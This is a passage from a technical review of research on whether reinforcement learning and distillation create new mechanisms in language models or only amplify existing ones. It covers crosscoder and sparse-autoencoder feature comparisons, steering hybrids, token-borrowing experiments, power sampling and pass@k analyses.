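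The reorganisation at layer 12 may also have contributed little to the improvement. Nagar and Tan patched activations between pairs of boards with different best moves. At layer 25, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without patching. At layers 13, 17 and 21, patching made no difference.

These results are good evidence that training didn't teach the models the concepts on the list, but weaker evidence that it built no new mechanism. The probes use activations from the end of the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning, so they can't detect anything it works out while writing. They also show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. A probe could separate impossible boards from legal ones perfectly, yet the models played on the impossible boards as if they were legal. Training could have connected such unused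 information to the choice of move, a form of recombination, without changing any probe's score.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same data

The weight comparisons suggested that reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues tested whether it also changes features less. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same mathematics data, then compared each trained model with its base model using a crosscoder. For each feature, they divided the length of its direction in the trained model by the sum of its lengths in both models. A result of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both, and 1 means only the trained model has it.

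Most features scored close to 0.5 after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But after supervised fine-tuning, a substantial number scored above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and others had nearly disappeared. Reinforcement learning produced very few features at either extreme. A crosscoder that covered all three models showed the same difference, as did a further comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

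Shi and colleagues used the kind of length penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some of the features near 1 may be shared features that the crosscoder shrank or split. The penalty affected both methods, so it is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, but it could exaggerate it. If supervised fine-tuning changes the strength of more features, more of them will be weak enough in one model for the penalty to erase them from that model. The safer conclusion is that supervised fine-tuning changes features more, whether or not it creates new ones.

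Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 most model-specific features at each of five checkpoints. During supervised fine-tuning, many features stayed in the top 50 from early on. During reinforcement learning, neighbouring checkpoints shared almost none of their top 50 features until late in the run, which the researchers interpret as a gradual search for useful features. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning makes hardly any feature stand out, so small random differences decide which 50 rank highest and the list keeps changing.

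Finally, they asked why training on mathematics also improved answers to general questions. They collected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right, then looked for features that were more active in the trained model on all five question sets. They found 50 such features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, and turning them up in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

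These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the trained model had answered every selected question correctly and the base model had answered every one wrongly. Any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. On questions with four options, an intervention that pushes the base model to a different option at random will correct a third of its errors. For the smaller model, the gains were between 21% and 38%. The fair comparison is with the effects of equally strong changes to random features.

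The smaller model's base version may also have had trouble with the answer format. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 20% on CommonsenseQA, the score expected from guessing among five options, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 78%. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model to 51% and left the larger one almost unchanged at 76%. If the 50 features help the model answer in the expected format, they would improve its scores on all five sets without any general gain in reasoning.

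### What makes a distilled model write "wait"

SAEs and crosscoders have to describe everything in the activations, most of which training leaves alone. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (a different team from the one behind *SparseRL-Sync*), modelled only the difference. They added a small network $T$, called a transcoder adapter, alongside each of the base model's MLPs and trained it to supply what the reasoning model's MLP does differently:

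$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x)$$

$$T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ responds to a pattern in the MLP's input $x$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature adds something to the output only when its pattern is present, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what it adds. In the version the researchers studied most closely, an average of 1.4 features per layer were active at each token.

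The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model was DeepSeek's distilled version of it, so these results concern distillation, not reinforcement learning. To isolate the MLP changes, the researchers also built a hybrid with the base model's MLPs and the reasoning model's other parts. It wrote short answers and showed little sign of reasoning. Adding the adapters restored the long answers and typically 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain. Changes to attention alone therefore can't explain the effects of distillation, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on lists of new attention heads.

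A language model then sorted a sample of 7,000 adapter features by the texts that activated them. About 48% resembled features found in any language model, 37% responded to technical content, and only 8.6% related to reasoning behaviours such as reconsidering an assumption. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. But a few features could account for most of the improvement, so counting them doesn't measure their importance. The activating texts also show only when the new computation runs. A feature that responds to algebra might supply a fact about algebra or change how the model checks its algebra.

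The researchers examined one reasoning behaviour in detail, writing "wait". In one solution, the model correctly concluded that two numbers sum to 70 and then wrote "Wait". The main contributors to that word were adapter features that directly promote words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but". Some of the input to these features came from features active on the prompt's fixed formatting, and the rest came from the text through the base model's mechanisms. The number 70 had no meaningful influence, and no feature appeared to check the answer or represent doubt. Other cases looked similar. At least in these cases, the word seems to have been a habit of style, although writing it may still lead the model to check its work afterwards.

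Hu and colleagues identified 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to the prompt's formatting, together about 2.4% of the total. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. The drop in "wait" is unsurprising, since the researchers had picked most of these features because they promote such words. Accuracy, a more telling measure here, stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell only on AIME 2025, from 26% to 20%. Adding both groups to the hybrid raised the frequency of "wait" from almost zero to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens, while adding either one alone had a much smaller effect.

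The hesitation features are new computation by construction, because the adapter contains only what the base model's MLPs don't do, but their inputs appear to exist already in the base model. Hu and colleagues connect this with work by Ward and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in a base model's activations that made a distilled reasoning model backtrack when they added it to that model's activations. Adding the same direction to the base model didn't cause backtracking, so training gave this effect to a representation the base model already had.

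This is the clearest example of recombination among the feature studies. It also shows why finding a direction in the base model doesn't prove that the model already had the behaviour. However, steering results depend on the strength of the intervention and the surrounding text. Zhu and colleagues got a base model to reconsider its work far more often by giving it the opening of a reasoning model's solution, so the direction might have more effect in a base model already writing in that style.

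### Features that rise from near zero

The strongest claim that reinforcement learning creates features comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Its authors trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and followed 24,576 features at layer 16 through 29 checkpoints. They measured how closely each feature $i$ is tied to reasoning with a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

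Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the feature's average activity on a chosen list of reasoning words, and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its average activity on all other words. $H_i$ is close to 1 if the feature responds to many kinds of reasoning word, and $\alpha$ sets how much $H_i$ affects the score. The scores of thirteen features began close to zero and rose steadily. One of these features responds to the phrase that introduces a boxed final answer, another to headings that break a problem into parts, and a third to "we can write" before a new equation. The researchers conclude that training built these behaviours from scratch.

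The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because a feature can be active and still score near zero. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.1% of all activity on reasoning words and 0.1% on other words, with $H_i$ equal to 1. Its score is zero, although it is active on both kinds of words. If training doubles its share on reasoning words, the score rises to 0.001 and the feature seems to have emerged, when training has only amplified it.

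The measurements also begin after the second training step, so they leave out the base model. The researchers trained their dictionary only on the final checkpoint, so it is bound to fit the end of the run best. Some features may appear to rise only because the dictionary fits earlier checkpoints less well. The base model already solved 65% of the MATH-500 problems, so it could almost certainly write equations and state final answers before this training.

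The same study compared training on problems of different difficulty. Training on hard problems, which the base model had failed in all eight attempts, produced 35 features that emerged only with that kind of training, against 4 for problems of medium difficulty. The researchers consider many of the 35 to be statistical artefacts. Training on the hard problems left the average score within about a point of the base model's 30.9%, while training on medium problems raised it to 38.1%, so the number of new features doesn't measure how much ability a model has gained.

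Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had learned to call software tools through reinforcement learning. Their crosscoder's dictionary has a part reserved for each model and a part for features they share. Strengthening one feature from the trained model's part raised that model's rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts.

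The feature responds to the markers around a tool call. In one example, the prompt listed several tools but contained no request. The trained model asked what the user wanted, but with the feature turned up, it made up a request to split a list of numbers into pairs and called the right tool for it. The grader counted this as correct. Shportko and colleagues therefore describe their result as a change in how readily the model calls tools, and they don't claim that the base model lacked the ability.

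The feature's place in the dictionary also doesn't show that training created it, because the crosscoder would reserve space for each model even if the two were identical. When the researchers used an ordinary crosscoder of the same size, the features weighted towards the trained model no longer formed a separate group. Steering still produced a gain of 70 points, but it required 33 features. Whether tool use appears to depend on one feature or dozens is therefore partly a result of how the crosscoder divides activations into features.

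### When a feature counts as new

Each of these studies uses its own definition of a changed or new feature:

| Study | Type of training | What the method learns from | What counts as changed or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Chat training | Both models | Nearly absent from the base model's activations |
| Du and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Starting model and all checkpoints | A change in average activity |
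| Nagar and Tan | Reinforcement learning | General text for the SAEs, labelled boards for the probes | A concept becomes easier to read or more prominent |
| Shi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning | All the models compared | A much longer direction in one model |
| Hu and colleagues | Distillation | The difference between the MLPs | Everything in the adapter |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Reinforcement learning | The final checkpoint | A reasoning score that rises from near zero |
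| Shportko and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Both models, with space reserved for each | A place in the reserved space |

The studies' definitions differ so much that their feature counts can't be compared. One study counted ten features whose activity changed a lot, while another counted thirteen that became more specific to certain words.

The results also depend on which layer is examined. At layer 12 of the tic-tac-toe model, training seemed to displace the concept of whose turn it is. At layer 18 of the same trained model, the concept's F-statistic was 5,379, slightly higher than at layer 12 before training. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 might have reported that the model had largely lost the concept.

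Different SAEs find different features even when trained on the same activations. Du and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on one layer's activations and compared the directions that reinforcement learning had strengthened most. Among the SAEs that keep only a few features active, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.30, well above the 0.05 expected by chance but far below the 1.0 of identical directions. All the SAEs showed formatting becoming more prominent and problem content less so. These comparisons are therefore more reliable for identifying the general kind of change than for identifying or counting specific features.

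To be convincingly new, a feature should be absent from the base model's activations at every layer, including the reconstruction error, on the kind of text the trained model writes. It should also appear in dictionaries of different types, and removing it should remove an ability that training added. The chat-specific features that Minder and colleagues found come closest, because they passed the check against the base model and also affect the chat model's output, but they concern matters such as when to refuse rather than how to solve harder problems.

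Passing all these tests would show only that a direction is new. A dictionary of directions at one layer doesn't record what activates each feature or what the feature affects, and Ward and colleagues found the change in those connections. The transcoder adapters capture only the connections that run through the MLPs. If reinforcement learning mostly joins old features in new ways, most of the methods in the table would detect little change.

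## Rebuilding the trained model's gains from the base model

Comparing features shows how two models differ, but not which differences make the trained one better. Some researchers therefore add one small part of what training changed to the base model and measure how much of the improvement this reproduces. If a small addition reproduces most of it, the base model probably already had most of the necessary mechanisms.

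The usual measure is the recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy on the same test, and the hybrid is the base model with the addition. In one experiment, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 63.4% of the MATH-500 problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 86.4%, and a hybrid of the two solved 84.4%. The hybrid gained 21 of the 23 points separating the base model from the reasoning model, so $R$ is 91%.

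The rate becomes unreliable when training has changed the score very little. On GSM8K, a hybrid built on the same base model had a rate of 82% because it gained 1.8 of a possible 2.2 points. In another pair, the trained model and the hybrid both scored three points lower than the base model. The formula gives a rate of 100% for that pair, although the researchers listed it as zero.

### Steering the base model at chosen moments

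Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reported these figures in the first version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which they revised heavily for publication in 2026. In the revised paper, they try to rebuild the difference between two models from parts that people can interpret, an approach they call constructive model diffing.

The researchers began by sorting the reasoning model's sentences into types. They collected its solutions to about 12,000 exam questions, averaged the activations within each sentence, and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the averages. These SAEs had between 5 and 50 features, compared with thousands in most SAEs, and at most three were active per sentence, so each feature stands for a broad type of sentence. A language model named the types from examples, producing labels such as "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Answer Declarations"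 and, because some questions were about law, "Legal Findings and Conclusions".

Next, they trained one steering vector per type. The base model read solutions by the reasoning model, and the researchers marked each place where its most probable next token differed from the one the reasoning model had written. At those places they trained a vector $V_c$ for each type $c$, along with a small network that sets its strength $\alpha$, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token:

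$$h' = h + \alpha(h, c)\, V_c$$

Here $h$ is the base model's activation at that position before steering. When the hybrid solves a new problem, the base model generates text while the reasoning model processes it. The autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to identify which type of step should come next, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

One problem was to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The hybrid's first estimate was 1. It then wrote that this seemed too low, tried $a=8$, $b=-8$ and $c=1$, and arrived at the correct answer, 17. On its own, the base model got the problem wrong. The hybrid steered about 12% of the tokens.

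The revised paper covers nine pairs of models. In four, the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. In another four, it was one of DeepSeek's distilled models. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained both ways. The final abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports that the hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for the reinforcement learning pairs but only 11% for the distilled ones. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones.

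The first version, from October 2025, suggested that distillation, like reinforcement learning, might mainly teach models when to use existing skills, even though its four distilled pairs recovered between 4% and 60% on MATH-500. Its headline recovery of "up to 91%" came from the fifth pair, QwQ, which it presented as an example of reinforcement learning. The revision dropped the claim about distillation, reclassified QwQ and added the four pairs trained by reinforcement learning alone.

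The method also changed, so the two headline figures aren't comparable. In the first version, the hybrid tried each vector at several strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, which let the reasoning model influence the wording directly. It also added a general vector for the reasoning model's overall answer style. On the QwQ pair, this style vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, which is 58% of the 23-point gap. Adding the specific vectors raised accuracy to 77.8% at random moments and 84.4% at the right moments, so timing accounted for about 7 points of the gap.

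There are also reasons to treat the 76% with caution. The base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning model was told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues did this so that the prompt wouldn't trigger any reasoning by itself, but a better prompt alone might have closed some of the gap they recovered. The hybrid also contains new trained parameters. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first layer of the network that sets the steering strength has almost 790,000 weights, while reinforcement learning can produce large gains by directly training only a few hundred.

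The low figure for distilled models is even harder to interpret, because steering can fail when distillation has added no new mechanism. The researchers cut the solutions used to train the vectors at 2,048 tokens, but distilled models often write much longer ones, so the vectors may have been trained mainly on the openings. Still, some independent evidence suggests that distillation changes more than timing. Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction that nothing in the base model responds to, so adding it can't help, even at the right moment.

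### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, borrowed words instead of vectors. (They are a different team from the one that measured connection strength in circuits.) They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The training raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In their hybrid, both models read the text so far, and each has a most probable next token. If the two tokens are the same, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the hybrid writes the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the hybrid solved 18.4% of the problems:

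$$R = \frac{18.44 - 10.00}{19.32 - 10.00} \approx 0.91$$

The paper reports 90.5% (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered 87% to 107% in three pairs of models, including one built on Llama.

Much of this result follows from the design, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds that the base model could do nearly everything already. Suppose both models always wrote their most probable token. The hybrid would use the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed and their shared token everywhere else, so its answer would match the trained model's word for word, regardless of what either model computed internally.

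Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same experiment in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. Wherever the two models chose different tokens, they replaced the base model's token with the trained model's. They used no random sampling, and they matched the trained model's accuracy exactly in all four of their pairs. They present this as causal proof that a few token choices produce the whole gain, but a perfect match was almost guaranteed, because replacing every differing token should reproduce the trained model's output. Their control, which inserted random alternatives, did no better than the base model, but that shows only that random tokens don't help.

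Zhang and colleagues' hybrid isn't guaranteed to match the trained model, because the base model samples with some randomness where the two models agree, but it stays close. Its answers averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 6,504 for the trained model and 3,248 for the base model. The 4% is therefore the informative part of the result, because it means that the two models nearly always prefer the same next token when given the same text. This is a fact about their outputs, and it is less surprising than it seems, since most tokens in a solution are easy to predict once the hard choices have been made.

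The trained model supplied about 4% of each answer, but that was about 250 tokens, far more than it takes to state an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the trained model's changes were ordinary wording, only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait", and another 2%, or about five per answer, were numbers. In some of those cases, the trained model may have supplied part of the calculation.

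### The choices that the trained model still makes

In both designs, the trained model runs alongside the base model and determines when to intervene. The hybrid can use anything the trained model has newly learned about making that choice, so it may reach correct answers even if the base model could not do so alone.

The recovery rate would be just as high whether reinforcement learning had built a new mechanism or only a stylistic habit, as one of the borrowed tokens shows. After adding 404 and 405 to get 809, the trained model preferred "Wait" as the next word, and the text continued with a remark that some cases might have been counted twice. The base model could do this check once "Wait" was written. But reinforcement learning may have built a new mechanism that detects possible double counting, and the hybrid would then borrow its output each time. The trained model might equally have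 a habit of writing "Wait" after totals, like the stylistic habit that Hu, Ward and colleagues found in a distilled model.

Choosing where to intervene seems to be the easier part. Akgül and colleagues found that the base model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, was 8 to 13 times higher where the trained model disagreed with it. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on six measures from the base model alone, such as its entropy and the probability of its top choice. The classifier ranked the positions where the models differed most above other positions at least 97% of the time.

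Choosing what to write at these points is harder. Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with the trained model's usual opening word and write its own most probable token at each disagreement. This gave 14.7% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's tokens. Fixed rules did much worse. Forcing "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section after a formula cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer, so the rule fails because it inserts the word in the wrong places.

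Akgül and colleagues point out that the trained model's preferred token was nearly always among the base model's top five, and usually ranked second. They infer that reinforcement learning selects among options that the base model already ranks highly. This accurately describes the output, but "So" and "But" are plausible at the start of almost any sentence in a solution, and a model that ranks them first and second may have no way to identify which one leads to the right answer.

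The steering experiments limit the trained model's help more strictly. Each vector represents a broad type of step and stays the same across problems, so it can't carry a particular number from the reasoning model. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the base model can carry out the steps itself. Neither design shows that the base model already had the rule for choosing which step to take. That rule could be a new mechanism or a new combination of old ones. Researchers have to remove the trained model from the hybrid to find out.

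### Changing only the opening words

The simplest intervention of this kind sets how the answer begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found effective openings without a trained model or any correct answers. They listed the 20 two-token openings that a base model was most likely to write on 30 training problems. They sampled 16 answers per problem with each opening, then kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often.

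For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay". With those two tokens fixed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, while the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. In Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained version. Reinforcement learning also made these openings more likely, from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. When Wang and colleagues also fixed the opening during training, further training improved accuracy very little.

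This is strong evidence of amplification, because the same two tokens go in front of every problem and carry no information about any of them. Longer answers alone don't explain the effect, since some other openings produced answers about twice as long but scored lower than no opening at all.

Wang and colleagues also traced the effect to the base model's training data. The last stage of Olmo's pretraining used selected data that included reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those reasoning texts began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and trained the model again. When answers started with "Chicken", this model scored 37% on MATH-500, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited data. The model apparently associates the opening with texts that contain careful reasoning.

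Later training can thus look like pure amplification when the base model has already learned to imitate other models during pretraining, as DeepSeek's base model may also have done. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, which fits this explanation if its training data contained less text from other models.

The opening accounts for less of the gain on Zhang and colleagues' AIME problems. Starting every answer with "Alright" raised their base model's score from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding a comma and "I" reduced the score to 11.6%, and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs, so the exact share is uncertain. After the same opening, the trained model's later tokens added another 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain.

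These results are compatible. Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen model for 300 steps on the MATH training problems, while Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller one for 460 steps on a different collection. The prompts and length limits also differed. A short run on familiar problems may mostly teach a model to start its solutions the right way, while more of the benefit of longer training may come from choices later in the solution.

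### Sharpening the base model's own probabilities

Another way to leave out the trained model is to sample differently. If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favours, researchers should be able to do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the probability $p(y)$ of each complete answer $y$ to a power and rescaled the results:

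$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, which sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. Suppose the first word can be A, which leads to one answer with probability 0.4, or B, which leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Lowering the temperature to a quarter reduces the chance of A from 40% to 16%, because B is the more probable first word. Power sampling raises it from 40% to 61%, because A leads to the most probable single answer.

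Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated the result. Their algorithm picks a random point in the answer, rewrites everything after it, and tends to keep whichever version the base model assigns a higher probability. It then repeats the process. On MATH-500, this used about nine times as many tokens as writing a single answer.

They reported results close to GRPO. Zhang and colleagues later found that the same method recovered little of the gain on MATH-500 and did no better on AIME than greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token:

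| Method | Karan and Du: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Zhang and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Zhang and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 71.1% | 9.6% |
| Low temperature or greedy | 69.0% | 71.8% | 13.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 73.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 84.4% | 22.9% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the ordinary sampling that each paper used as its baseline. In Karan and Du's experiment, power sampling recovered 87% of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO, but lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a moderately low temperature, which left less randomness to remove.

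Power sampling also did better than GRPO on some tests outside mathematics. One of those comparisons is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO had reduced the programming score of the small model Phi-3.5-mini from 21% to 13%, leaving a low score to beat.

The length of the answers matters too. Karan and Du's answers averaged 679 tokens on MATH-500 and could not exceed 3,072. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens but kept the same number of blocks and rewriting steps, so each round of rewriting had to cover 512 new tokens instead of 192. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Repeated text is highly predictable, so a method that favours probable text may also favour repetition.

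Two later papers improved the sampler. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidate answers at once. It matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons and ran 7 to 40 times faster. In *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues found that the sharpened probabilities differ from the original ones mainly at a small number of uncertain points. They concentrated the rewriting there and reached 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Neither paper reports AIME results. A similar restriction didn't help when Zhang and colleagues tried it on AIME.

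Even a perfect sampler would have no information about which answers are correct. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time, each always worded the same way. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ lowers the chance of the right answer to 3%. The optimal policy under a penalty for drifting from the base model multiplies the odds of a correct answer, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it raises that chance to 98%. Both use only answers that the base model can already give. The failure of power sampling on hard problems is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen, but it isn't evidence of a new mechanism.

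### Training only where the model is uncertain

Akgül and colleagues trained a model on the correctness of its answers without a full run of reinforcement learning. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples 20 answers from the base model to each of 150 problems and keeps 50 problems on which some answers were right and others wrong. In those answers, it finds the tokens where the base model was most uncertain, typically a few percent of all tokens. Training then makes those tokens more probable if the answer was correct and less probable if it was wrong, while a penalty keeps the model's predictions for the other tokens close to the base model's. Training updates only a small LoRA adapter.

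ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 50.2%. Two published models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 49.6% and 43.6%. On the 7-billion-parameter version, ReasonMaxxer averaged 47.2% over six benchmarks, while the same two reinforcement learning recipes averaged 41.0% and 48.5%. Akgül and colleagues estimate that ReasonMaxxer's training cost $5, compared with $600 and $6,300 for the two recipes.

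The method is close to a single round of GRPO, with the same formula for the advantage, although they call it free of reinforcement learning. Learning from wrong answers also mattered, since training only on the correct ones reached 39.8%. The result shows that the base model's own attempts contain enough information to learn better choices without a trained model supplying them, at least on problems the base model sometimes solves.

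Some of the models in the comparison score suspiciously low. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the two recipes, gets 64.6% on MATH-500 with 32 billion parameters but 73.2% with 7 billion. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model gets 43.6%, while Venhoff and colleagues measured 78.6% for the same model in the first version of their paper. A tight limit on answer length could explain such scores, since it would hurt models that reason at length. ReasonMaxxer may therefore match reinforcement learning only under conditions that hold the trained models back. No model trained with ReasonMaxxer exceeded 20% on AIME 2024, where R1-Zero reached 77.9%.

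## Whether the base model could already solve the problems

Researchers can also compare a base model with its trained version by giving both many attempts at the same problems. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training may only have made rare successes common. But if only the trained model solves some of the problems, training has extended what the model can do, though not necessarily by building a new mechanism.

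### Success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 256 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 23%.

Researchers don't know the true success rate, so they sample $n$ attempts at each problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. They then average the following over all problems:

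$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ include no correct one. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs miss the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed 25% success rate into $1-(1-0.25)^2$ gives 44%. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, while the formula above is unbiased.

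A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of about 1%, because a model with that rate would fail all 256 about 8% of the time. A problem that looks unsolvable at $k = 256$ may therefore be solved at a larger $k$.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known use of this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They used six benchmarks, with $k$ up to 128 on most of the larger ones and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also tested two programming models and one that answers questions about images, but the starting models in those comparisons had already had some post-training.

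The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

The curves can cross only if training makes some problems harder for the model. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

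Yue and colleagues followed the losses in a run of their own, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
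| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Across the six algorithms compared, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%. A moderate amount of reinforcement learning thus seems to leave the range of problems the model can solve about the same, and longer training on the same problems narrows it.

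Trained models vary their answers less, but this seems to explain only a small part of why they fall behind their base models at large $k$. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, it improved only slightly and remained behind. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

The two models also tended to solve the same problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

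Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives each next token of a text a higher probability on average. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the lower-perplexity solutions among the base model's own. This is weak evidence that the base model might have written them, because an average over tokens hides rare choices. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of nearly 1, the whole solution becomes a thousand times less probable, but its perplexity rises by only 0.7%.

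DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k on the pass@k curve, whereas a version of the same base trained by reinforcement learning did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher. But the two models were trained very differently.

*The Invisible Leash*, by Wu and colleagues, provides a closer comparison of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, because both started from the same base model and used the same dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt per problem (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% against 66.9%). The base model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts.

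### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts, so luck may account for much of a base model's success at large $k$.

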